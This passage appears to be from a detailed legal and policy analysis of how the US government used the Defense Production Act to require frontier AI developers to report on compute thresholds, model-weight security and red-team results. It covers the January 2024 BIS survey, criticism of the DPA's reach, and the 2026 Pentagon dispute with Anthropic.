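By late 2026, the main weakness of the 10^26 threshold was that it had become too high for many leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. This is the developer's account of its own models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the totals are not low merely because they omit the later stages of training.

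If the order and its interim threshold had still been in force, Anthropic would not have had to report who held the weights of those models, how it protected them, or how the models performed in red-team tests. Another company whose models all stayed below the threshold would not have had to report on any models.

Anthropic might still have had to report on its largest models. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and considers 3 × 10^26 possible for the first Fable 5 model. Under the proposed rule, one model above 10^26 operations would have been enough for BIS to send Anthropic its questions. Those questions covered the weights of "any" dual-use foundation models, and the definition of that term contained no computing threshold, so BIS could have argued that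 Anthropic had to include its smaller models too. Anthropic could have replied that BIS intended the requirements only for models that met the technical conditions.

The cluster test would have made up for this only in part. Cluster reports under the order would not have covered weights. The proposed rule would have gone further by also giving developers with covered clusters duties concerning their models. But a developer that rents its machines might not "possess" a cluster under the rule, and a smaller developer might not need one that large. Nesov guesses that some Claude Opus models needed the computing power of about 25,000 H100s. A cluster of that size has only a quarter of the threshold speed in 16-bit arithmetic and half in 8-bit, but it could still perform 10^26 operations in about four months.

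The largest developers would have had more trouble staying below the cluster threshold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. That is enough for about 20 clusters at the threshold. The cluster test would therefore probably have covered the companies that own the most hardware but missed efficient developers that rent a modest amount.

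Commerce could have lowered the model threshold, since the order required it to update the conditions regularly. Nesov's figures suggest how soon it might have needed to. If training methods became three times as efficient, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would take 10^26 and no longer exceed the threshold. But a lower threshold would also have covered many more models, including older and weaker ones.

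AI companies have since discussed a measure that does not depend on computation. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient training method would lower the loss even if the developer used less computation. However, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone could miss dangerous abilities a model gains in that stage.

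## The Defense Production Act power and the dispute over its reach

President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI developers answer questions about their model weights. The DPA is a Korean War law best known for putting military orders ahead of civilian ones, but Section 705 also lets the government collect information from companies. BIS had run surveys of American industries since 1986. Critics argued that Biden was using a law about production to regulate a new technology.

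### The three active titles

Congress modeled the DPA on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which let the government direct industry during the Second World War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a Congressional Research Service history (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), describes how most of those powers lapsed after 1945 and how the Korean War led the Truman administration to seek new ones. The Act that Congress passed in September 1950 had seven titles, which included powers to requisition property, ration consumer goods, and fix wages and prices. Four titles expired in 1953, and Congress has kept renewing the other three.

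| Title | Main powers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put government orders ahead of others, require companies to accept contracts, allocate materials and services | Orders to make ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| III | Expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies | Money for coal plants and a gas pipeline in 2026 |
| VII | Collect information from companies, arrange voluntary agreements between them; also contains the Act's definitions | The January 2024 survey of AI developers |

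Section 705 is in Title VII, so Biden's use of it did not require a developer to make, sell or change a model. But survey answers can lead officials to use the other titles. If BIS found that the military depended on a developer with poor security, the government might consider helping to pay for improvements under Title III.

### What section 705 allows

Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the President may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as "necessary or appropriate", in the President's discretion, to enforce or administer the Act. The President may require any person to keep records and submit reports, and may inspect that person's "premises or property" and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can support the national defense.

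Biden's order used only part of the government's power under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. It asked developers to describe their security, but Section 705 would also have let the government check their answers by visiting a data center or questioning a security chief under oath.

The section sets two conditions for starting an inquiry. A competent official must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was probably easy to meet in January 2024, because the voluntary commitments had not covered reports on who held the weights.

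Section 705 also authorizes the government only to collect information. If a developer had reported that it kept weights on its researchers' laptops, BIS could not have used this section to make the developer move the weights.

### From the President to BIS

Congress gave the power to the President. In 2012, President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 delegated DPA powers to the heads of federal departments, including the Secretary of Commerce. Commerce then delegated its information-gathering power to BIS, according to BIS's Federal Register notice.

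BIS could already send surveys under the 2012 delegation, so Biden's 2023 order did not have to create a new power. It told Commerce which companies to question and what to ask them. That instruction ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but BIS could still send surveys.

### How an industrial base survey works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally uses section 705 for industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires about a particular industry. It has completed more than 60 since 1986, on subjects including rocket propulsion, semiconductors, health care and strategic materials. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a notice that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 organizations involved in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. They want to find out how costs, delays and the process of qualifying parts for military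 use hold the industry back.

That is a typical subject for a survey, since the government wants more of a product and asks manufacturers what limits production. The AI survey went to a much smaller industry, and some of the questions were about dangers rather than obstacles to production. BIS's general guidance lists facilities, suppliers, employment, finances and research among the usual survey topics. It does not list cybersecurity, but it lets BIS choose different questions for each industry.

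*Industrial Base Surveys*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contains the rules for these surveys. These rules would have answered several arguments a developer might have made about its weights. Suppose BIS sends Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, a survey asking for every place where it stores a copy of its model.

1. A letter comes with the survey. It explains the survey's objectives, how the results will help the government, and how BIS will keep the answers confidential.
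2. Larkfield has to answer the question as BIS wrote it. If BIS asks for each location, "in the United States and Ireland" will not do, because the rules treat a summary in place of the requested detail as noncompliance.
3. Larkfield's contract with its cloud provider may forbid it to describe the provider's security. It must answer anyway, since the duty under the DPA overrides private confidentiality agreements.
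4. If Larkfield needs more time, it can ask for an extension, which is generally no longer than two weeks. The original deadline applies until BIS agrees to change it.
5. A Larkfield official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of the company's knowledge. BIS can send back an incomplete response and set a new deadline.

BIS may exempt a company that, for instance, has no physical presence in the United States or has been in business for less than a year. Larkfield's Dublin subsidiary might get an exemption on the first ground. BIS can also excuse a company when answering would be impractical or take too much time.

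A precise survey question would therefore have ruled out the one-sentence answer that clause (B) might have allowed. How much detail the government received depended largely on how BIS wrote its questions.

### Secrecy and penalties

A truthful answer about weights would help a thief by showing where the copies are and how the developer protects them. Section 705(d) prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing information that the President considers confidential, or that a company asks it to keep confidential, unless the President finds that secrecy would harm the national defense. BIS's rules extend this protection to every survey answer, whether or not the company asks, and let the Under Secretary who heads the bureau decide on exceptions.

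An official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. BIS publishes results only in aggregate, without naming companies. It also treats the answers, and the fact that a company took part, as exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records.

These rules leave some doubt about whether one agency may share a company's answers with another. Until 1992, a special rule in section 705 for old price-control records expressly barred disclosure "to another Federal agency" in most cases. The general rule that remains has no such phrase. A company might argue that BIS would be disclosing its answers by passing them to an intelligence agency, while the government could reply that Congress knew how to forbid such sharing and did not do so here.

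A company or person who willfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalties. A $10,000 fine would do little to deter a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, although the prison term might deter its executives.

BIS can also subpoena the missing answers without bringing a criminal case. If the company still refuses, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply. Disobeying that order is contempt of court, for which section 705 sets no maximum penalty. A large developer would probably have taken the risk of contempt more seriously than the fine.

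### BIS's case for treating AI as a defense matter

BIS began its argument in the 2024 notice by describing how American manufacturers already used AI. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used it to improve maneuverability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar used it to pick out signals from noise, and cybersecurity companies used it to detect attacks faster. BIS said dual-use foundation models might improve all of these products further.

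Other countries were working to put the same kind of model into their own defenses. BIS concluded that American defense companies would need such models to stay competitive, and noted that under the DPA, American industry's ability to support the national defense includes its international competitiveness. The government therefore had to be ready to make sure defense companies could get these models.

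Each subject of the reports then had a purpose:

- The number of developers, and their plans, would help officials decide whether to encourage the development of more models or of particular types.
- Information about training and testing would help them judge whether a model was reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone.
- Information about cybersecurity would help them decide which models were safe to build into essential products.
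- Test results on dangerous capabilities would help defense companies prepare for adversaries who used such models.

The reliability argument is strongest for tampering. If an intruder alters a model that guides a missile, the weapon may fail, which bears directly on defense production. Theft is harder to fit into an argument about supply, because the American military could keep using a model after China stole it.

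BIS also wrote that the information would help the government ensure adequate safeguards to "prevent the theft or misuse of dual-use foundation models by foreign adversaries". A stolen model would reduce the American advantage and could help the thief attack. This was a better reason to ask who possessed the weights than the need to keep models available, but BIS gave it only part of one sentence in a long explanation.

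The public explanation also came late, more than seven months after BIS sent out the survey. Under BIS's rules, the letter accompanying the survey should have stated the survey's objectives to recipients, but outsiders had to judge the legal basis mainly from the order.

### The objection that the DPA is about production

Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, was among the critics. She wrote *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. She accepted that section 705 was a plausible source for the reporting requirement, but objected that the President may collect information only to carry out the Act, and that the Act exists to make sure critical goods and services are available for the national defense.

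Mehra supported this reading with the Act's history. Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand industry and to stockpile minerals. Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Reagan to develop materials and electronics for weapons. During the pandemic, Trump and Biden used it to obtain medical supplies and vaccines. In each case the government needed a tangible product.

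Mehra thought AI did not fit the pattern. It was not in short supply, and the industry earned more than $214 billion in the year after the order. Biden's reporting requirement concerned "abstract knowledge" rather than goods, and she thought the government would use the information mainly to design future regulations.

She also objected to the order's reasons, quoting passages about fraud, discrimination, worker displacement and the labeling of AI-generated content. These subjects have little to do with defense, but the passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 had its own statement of purpose, which directed Commerce to make sure that "safe, reliable, and effective AI" remained continuously available, for uses that included national defense and protecting critical infrastructure.

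This wording shows that the order's drafters had the DPA's purposes in mind, but a President could attach the same phrase to almost any demand. Whether the requirement served those purposes depends on what Congress wrote in the Act.

### The words on industry studies

The sentence that Congress added in 2003 is the government's best answer to the argument about scarcity. It lets officials study the "capabilities" of American industry, and a study can be useful because nobody yet knows whether there is a shortage. Congress wrote scarcity into other parts of the Act but not into section 705. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes a condition in Title I that requires the President to find that a material is "scarce and critical".

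Mehra quotes the sentence on industry studies but bases her argument on the sentence before it, which ties the President's discretion to enforcing or administering the Act. The two can be read together in her favor, to mean that a study must also be preparation for some use of the Act's production powers. Even under that reading, BIS could point to its plan to learn whether defense companies would have enough reliable models and whether the government needed to support model development.

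The same sentence supports questions about custody fairly well. In a survey of shipbuilders, the government might ask who owns each shipyard and how the owner protects it from sabotage, because both affect whether the Navy can rely on the yard. A model's weights are also a productive asset, and asking who owns and holds them is similar.

The government had more trouble with how long the reporting would last. Under BIS's rules, a survey gathers information for an assessment and a corresponding study, which suggests that the work eventually ends. Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis", and BIS later proposed to collect them every quarter. A critic could reasonably argue that what BIS called an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry" was supervision.

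Section 705 allows the President to require reports by regulation, so requiring them repeatedly is not in itself unlawful. But a single survey in January 2024 was easier to defend as an industry study than indefinite quarterly reports would have been.

### Whether weights are critical infrastructure

The DPA's definition of national defense extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, some emergency preparedness, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress added the words on critical infrastructure in the same 2003 law that confirmed the power to conduct industry studies. Mehra notes that Congress was then mainly worried about terrorist attacks on systems such as power grids, banks and telecommunications.

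The Act defines critical infrastructure as physical or "cyber-based" systems and assets so vital that their "degradation or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. A weight file is cyber-based, and by 2026 many organizations relied on AI models. But copying a weight file to steal it does not degrade or destroy it, so the definition fits tampering or sabotage better than theft.

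A better argument is that securing the weights would help protect infrastructure that a stolen model could harm, whether or not the weights were themselves infrastructure. Someone might use a stolen model to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, for example. The order listed powerful cyberattacks among its examples of dangerous tasks, so the connection was plausible.

Mehra rejects the argument that weights or advanced AI tools might count as critical infrastructure because, in her view, the Act's structure and history point to shortages and tangible needs. Her reasoning is stronger against the claim about weights than against the claim about the grid, because she counts protecting a grid from attack among the Act's purposes.

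BIS made surprisingly little use of this argument. It quoted the definition of national defense in its notice but stopped before the sentence that covers critical infrastructure. It gave the security of important systems as an example of what AI can do, but based its legal case on the needs of defense companies.

### The major questions doctrine

Mehra also thought the order might fail under the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress has given the executive branch a power of great "economic and political significance" unless the statute is clear. The leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA*, concerned the powers of the Environmental Protection Agency. Mehra acknowledged that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, but thought they might extend it to an executive order that directs agencies.

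Mehra cited the cost of preparing detailed disclosures and possible delays to new products as evidence of economic significance, although she had no dollar figures. She cited the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024 as evidence of political significance.

The number of bills shows that AI regulation was a major political subject, but that does not make a questionnaire a major exercise of power. BIS estimated that its proposed rule would affect at most 15 companies, and they could have complied without altering a model or delaying its release. The method was also familiar, since the government had used section 705 to collect information from other industries for decades.

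Section 4.2 did not require companies to give satisfactory answers before releasing a model. The objection would have been stronger if it had, or if Commerce had used section 705 to collect reports from thousands of software companies, because Commerce would then have been claiming a power to license AI.

### What would have satisfied Mehra

Mehra did not think the DPA was useless for AI. She proposed three requirements for a lawful order:

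- a concrete connection, or "nexus", with national defense capabilities;
- a focus on specific, identifiable threats;
- measures tied to tangible defense needs.

The first comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Bill Clinton issued under a law on government purchasing. The court wanted a clear connection between the order and the law's purposes, however broadly Congress had worded the law.

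Of the subjects in section 4.2, weight security comes closest to meeting this test, because the threat was specific, namely theft by foreign states such as China. Mehra herself thought courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Courts tend to give Presidents more room in foreign affairs and national security, and she cited *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court's decision on restricting entry to the country.

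Clause (B) asked for something very similar. She thought its weakness was the rest of the order, which had computing thresholds and wide social aims. She warned that it was not enough to claim that less misuse of AI might in theory help against an adversary. She would have found it much harder to oppose an order limited to the theft of weights by foreign governments.

No court appears to have decided the question. A developer could have raised it by suing Commerce, or by refusing to answer and contesting the subpoena. Mehra wrote in January 2025 about how judges might rule, and Trump revoked the order that month, which left no continuing requirement to challenge. The Act's wording on industry studies still gives the government the better case for a single survey about weights.

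Presidents of both parties continue to use the Act broadly. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes both parties' administrations for subsidizing favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". In October 2026 the Trump administration announced $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Such projects show how broadly the executive branch reads the Act, but they only weakly support using it to require the AI reports, because the definition of national defense names energy production but not AI.

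### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, a dispute over a much stronger DPA power again raised the question of how the act applies to AI. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

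Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the threat the next day in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which lets the government compel companies to act. Biden had used only Title VII's power to collect information. Rozenshtein called the change an "enormous escalation".

The government regularly uses its priority power under Title I to move its orders, including orders for software, ahead of other customers'. If it used this power to order Claude, it would get faster access to the same product that everyone else buys. Title I also lets the President require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions that the President chooses. Administrations have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are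 uncertain.

Rozenshtein considered two demands that Hegseth might make. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it sold no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favored the government.

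If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, the demand would look more like an order for a new product. The Act does not clearly require a company to make something it does not ordinarily supply, and forced retraining might also raise free speech questions.

A demand for a copy of Claude's weights would raise a similar problem. Anthropic sells access to the model and keeps the weights, so it could argue that a copy is a different product. The government might answer that Anthropic would not have to make anything new, since the file already exists. Section 705 would be a poor basis for such a demand because it is meant for obtaining information for a study or for administering the Act, not for acquiring a working model.

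Biden had already applied the DPA to AI. According to Rozenshtein, that made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but it did not make every demand lawful. The precedent was also limited, because no court had approved it and a power to ask an industry questions is weak evidence of a power to direct what its companies sell.

Rozenshtein found it ironic that Republicans had criticized Biden's reporting requirement as overreach and a Republican administration was now threatening to use a far more coercive part of the same Act. He also found the threat hard to reconcile with Hegseth's description of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", because a DPA order would imply that the military could not do without Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon did designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as the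 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that November.

### Whether the power still exists

Section 705 was in force as of 5 December 2026 but was due to expire within a week. Most of the DPA expires on a set date unless Congress extends it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950.

| Date | What happened to the DPA |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The six-year extension that Congress passed in 2018 ended |
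| October to November 2025 | Most of the Act's powers lapsed |
| November 2025 | Congress renewed them, with a new end date of 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap law moved the end date to 11 December 2026 |

The stopgap law mainly kept federal agencies funded at existing levels, and the DPA extension was one of many short clauses in it. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text of the extension, in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces one date with another and does not change the substance of the Act.

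The effect of a lapse on section 705 is less clear than the Act's end date suggests. The section gives the President its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Read alone, this would let BIS keep collecting information until December 2028. But a note in the U.S. Code on the termination of section 705 refers to the provision containing the Act's end date. A company surveyed during a lapse could argue that the whole section had expired, including the two-year extension.

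Congress has sometimes renewed the Act retroactively after a lapse. The Act expired in October 1990, and Congress renewed it in August 1991, backdating the renewal to the day of expiry. A company that ignored a survey during a lapse would therefore be taking a risk. The Act also provides that its expiry does not block a prosecution or lawsuit over a violation that occurred before it.

A longer renewal now before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), from Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, proposed adding the renewal to the annual defense bill.

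The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 for anyone who refuses to provide information and for officials who disclose it unlawfully. The higher fine would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model, so the threat of a court order would remain a more effective way to enforce the law.

Another clause would stop the President from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information. BIS could presumably still ask how many employees can copy a model's weights, but a developer might cite the clause if BIS asked for those employees' names and background checks.

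H.R. 7688 would also narrow Title I by limiting priority orders to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out in ordinary times. The bill would take a different approach to information about AI by creating a subcommittee on emerging technology that would consider AI among other fields and analyze effects on activities essential to the national defense.

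This suggests the House committee sees AI as a proper subject for the DPA. But the changes the Congressional Research Service describes would neither expressly authorize nor forbid reports on model weights. If a future President ordered such reports, the government would still have to rely on the general language of section 705, and a developer could raise the same objections.

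## The January 2024 survey and what the government learned

BIS sent its survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024. Officials later said in general terms that companies had answered, but the government appears never to have published a finding about how well those companies protected their model weights.

### How the public heard about the survey

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the survey the same day at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI and Google will be required to notify the government* (2024), relying on Wired's reporting, quotes her as saying that companies would have to tell Commerce "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data "so we can review it".

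Raimondo did not mention weights in that passage. The law firm Akin's summary, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), lists the "ownership of data being fed to the model" among the order's reporting requirements. Section 4.2 contained no such requirement. It required companies to report who owned the weights, so somebody may have confused the weights with the training data.

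Journalists wrote about the requirement as if it had not yet taken effect. In the Wired story *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, Knight (2024) expected it to take effect perhaps the following week and named OpenAI, Google and Amazon among the companies affected.

On 29 January, the White House announced that Commerce had used the DPA to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, White House adviser Ben Buchanan told an interviewer that officials wanted to know whether AI systems were safe before companies released them. The publication also reported that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials presented the requirement as a check on what models might do to the public and said little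 about theft.

Even specialists did not know exactly what Commerce had done. In September 2024, just after BIS mentioned the survey in the notice of its proposed rule, Mondaq's legal analysis *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* concluded that "it now appears" the January announcement had referred to a mandatory survey. The survey was by then more than seven months old.

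### The approval behind the questionnaire

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a covered request for information unless the request displays a valid control number from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Getting a number for a new questionnaire can take a long time. BIS avoids that wait with a standing approval, number 0694-0119, that covers its surveys of industries important to national security. The approval probably helped BIS meet the order's 90-day deadline.

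The Bureau of Industry and Security applied to renew the approval in 2025. Its supporting statement, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys the bureau had conducted since the previous renewal. That assessment is almost certainly the January 2024 survey.

The AI survey was an odd fit for this approval. BIS told OMB that it expected to survey about 28,000 companies a year and that each would need about 11 hours to answer. Most questions would cover ordinary business matters, with "a few non-standard questions" in some surveys. A survey about biological weapons tests and the custody of model weights would have consisted largely of non-standard questions. A developer might have objected that BIS had gone beyond what OMB approved, but no company is known to have done so.

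### What the questionnaire asked

BIS did not include the questionnaire in its September notice or give the number or names of the recipients. It described them only as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The notice refers readers to a government database of earlier surveys under the same approval, which may contain a copy of the questionnaire.

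In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, describes the survey's recipients as "selected AI companies" but does not give a number. BIS's estimate that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds suggests a small group, although BIS may also have questioned companies that turned out to be below them.

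The best evidence that the survey covered weights is BIS's statement in the Federal Register notice that it had used the survey to collect "information responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)". Those requirements include clause (B), on the ownership, possession and protection of weights. BIS also planned to let companies that had answered the survey completely report only what had changed since, which would have made little sense if the survey had left out weights.

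A trade association's complaints reveal more about the other questions. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, commented on the proposed rule in October. Its criticisms are specific enough to suggest that some of its members had seen the survey. They indicate that BIS asked about:

- scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's general performance;
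- evaluations of dangerous capabilities;
- whether a company would pause the development or deployment of a model;
- the part that outside evaluators played in a company's decisions.

SIIA thought some of these questions reflected a misunderstanding of how companies worked. It wrote that outside evaluators were useful for assessing risk but were usually not in a position to decide whether a model was suitable for release. It also wanted companies to be able to explain that many safeguards belong partly in the application built around a model. In its view, the right question was often whether a company had suitable safeguards, rather than whether it would pause.

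SIIA asked BIS to allow "more open-ended, explanatory responses". The request is consistent with BIS's usual method, a spreadsheet with drop-down menus, check boxes and as few open questions as possible. If BIS asked about weights this way, the answers would have been easier to compare than the free descriptions that clause (B) seemed to invite, but they could also have left out a good deal. Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, might check "yes" for encryption because its master copy is encrypted, even though 30 unencrypted checkpoints remain on its researchers' storage system.

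SIIA did not complain about any question on weights, but BIS may still have asked some that companies found easier to answer than those about pauses and evaluators.

### What officials said they received

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave its fullest public account of the answers in a press release for the order's first anniversary, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). According to the release, companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The table compares this account with the requirements of section 4.2(a) and the White House announcement in January.

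| Subject of the required reports | White House, January 2024 | Commerce, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to train models | Not mentioned | Received |
| Protection of the training process | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who owned and possessed the weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Protection of the weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Red-team results | Companies must report | Received |
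| Large computing clusters | Companies must report | Received |

Neither account mentions security. Commerce may have limited its press release to subjects that most readers would understand, or it may have preferred not to draw attention to the descriptions it held of the companies' defenses. The companies' answers on weights may also have been incomplete. The September notice makes that less likely but does not rule it out, because BIS did not confirm that every recipient had answered every question.

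The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the January questionnaire a "pilot survey" but gives no results. The trade publication MeriTalk misread the release, reporting that the pilot had "found" that the information would be "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards". BIS had mentioned the pilot in one sentence and used the phrase about standards in the next, as its own argument for the new rule.

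### What officials may have learned in private

The government may have learned more than it published. BIS had the power to demand complete answers, and Commerce confirmed that companies had reported on at least three subjects. If the companies also answered on weights, a few officials would have known by the spring of 2024 which developers could list every copy of their models. RAND, by contrast, had to rely on interviews and public information for its study that year.

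The proposed rule offers a few hints about whether officials used anything they learned from the survey. BIS changed several details of how to define a cluster and count operations, as an agency might after reading real answers, although it did not attribute the changes to the survey. But it copied the order's wording on weights and left the same terms undefined. This is weak evidence that BIS had learned little about custody from the survey, since it intended to put its detailed questions in a later questionnaire.

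BIS's September estimate of zero to 15 covered companies is also a strangely wide range for an agency that had already questioned the industry. BIS may still have been unable to tell from the answers which companies were covered, or it may have kept the range vague to avoid revealing what companies had told it.

### Why the public record is so thin

Section 705(d) of the DPA and BIS's rules kept each company's answers confidential. The order did not require anyone to publish a summary of the answers, whereas its section on openly released weights led to a public report by NTIA.

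The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still have written a public report, as it usually does. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page directs readers to the results of "most" of its industrial base assessments. Bullock notes that these surveys have typically led to long assessment documents, and that BIS produced one on the AI industry in 1994.

The timing probably made a final report on the 2024 survey less likely. BIS told OMB that it typically delivers a final report within 12 to 18 months of a formal study request. The report would therefore have been due between October 2024 and April 2025 if counted from the day Biden signed the order, or between January and July 2025 if counted from the day the survey went out. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the officials then in charge of BIS had little reason to finish a study that the order had prompted. In its 2025 application,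 BIS listed the AI assessment as conducted but did not mention a finished report.

### The records lawsuit

Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, tried to get government records about the requirement before the survey existed. It sent Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests to Commerce and NIST on 14 November 2023, two weeks after Biden signed the order.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked Commerce for records of the legal authority behind section 4.2 and for unpublished final guidance on AI, according to its *Complaint* (2024). It also requested emails to and from Raimondo, her deputy and several other officials that mentioned AI together with terms such as "Defense Production Act" or "White House". It asked NIST for records on the founding, funding and powers of the new AI Safety Institute.

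The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) replied the next day that it could not meet the usual limit of 20 working days. It cited "unusual circumstances", namely the need to collect records from other offices, which allowed it ten more working days. Commerce also told the foundation that it could not search the emails of officials responsible for carrying out section 4.2 without their names or job titles. Those officials probably knew the most about the coming survey.

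By the foundation's count, NIST's deadline passed on 13 December and Commerce's on 28 December. Neither had produced any records when the foundation sued them in the federal district court in Washington on 10 January 2024 (No. 24-0091). It asked the court to order both agencies to process the requests and release all records the law did not exempt.

The foundation announced the suit in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), dated 26 January, the day BIS sent out the survey. The announcement described the DPA as a law for wars and emergencies and questioned why the administration was using it on developers that might have no government contracts.

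The foundation could not have asked for survey answers, because BIS had not yet sent companies any questions. But it had asked for records up to the day Commerce began its search. If that was in March 2024, for example, the request would have covered Raimondo's emails about the survey, although Commerce could have withheld confidential passages. Even if the foundation had won completely, the records would probably have revealed more about the officials' legal reasoning than about any company's model weights.

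The outcome of the suit is unclear. Law360 lists joint status reports from 16 and 29 April 2024 in a case with the same name, but it gives no case number, so the reports may belong to another lawsuit between the same parties. When the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) announced its opposition to the proposed rule in October 2024, it did not mention having obtained any records. Americans for Prosperity's *Defense Production Act*, a web page that collects the group's posts on the subject, also reports no outcome, but this is weak evidence because the page omits even the foundation's announcement that it had sued.

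People outside government have since used the same law to ask about newer AI policies. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September 2026, seeks records on how federal agencies have dealt with frontier AI models. It cites an executive order Trump signed in June 2026.

### The case for secrecy

An answer about weights that is useful to the government would also help a thief, so the government's files become a target. Someone who broke into BIS's files could learn about the defenses of every company that had answered, whereas a break-in at one developer might reveal only that developer's defenses.

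BIS acknowledged in September 2024 that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. By then it had been holding survey answers for months. SIIA objected to sending an encrypted attachment and its password in separate emails, since anyone who got into the inbox would have both. Companies may well have returned the survey this way. SIIA wanted BIS to keep the answers in an isolated system with strict limits on access and on copying data out, and it pointed to recent breaches of information held by the government.

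In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommended end-to-end encryption so that only authorized BIS staff could read the messages. METR also wanted BIS to explain how it might share answers inside and outside the government. BIS partly did so in its 2025 statement to OMB, where it promised not to share companies' answers with any "non-government entity" except in aggregate. This suggests that BIS considers itself free to share them with other agencies.

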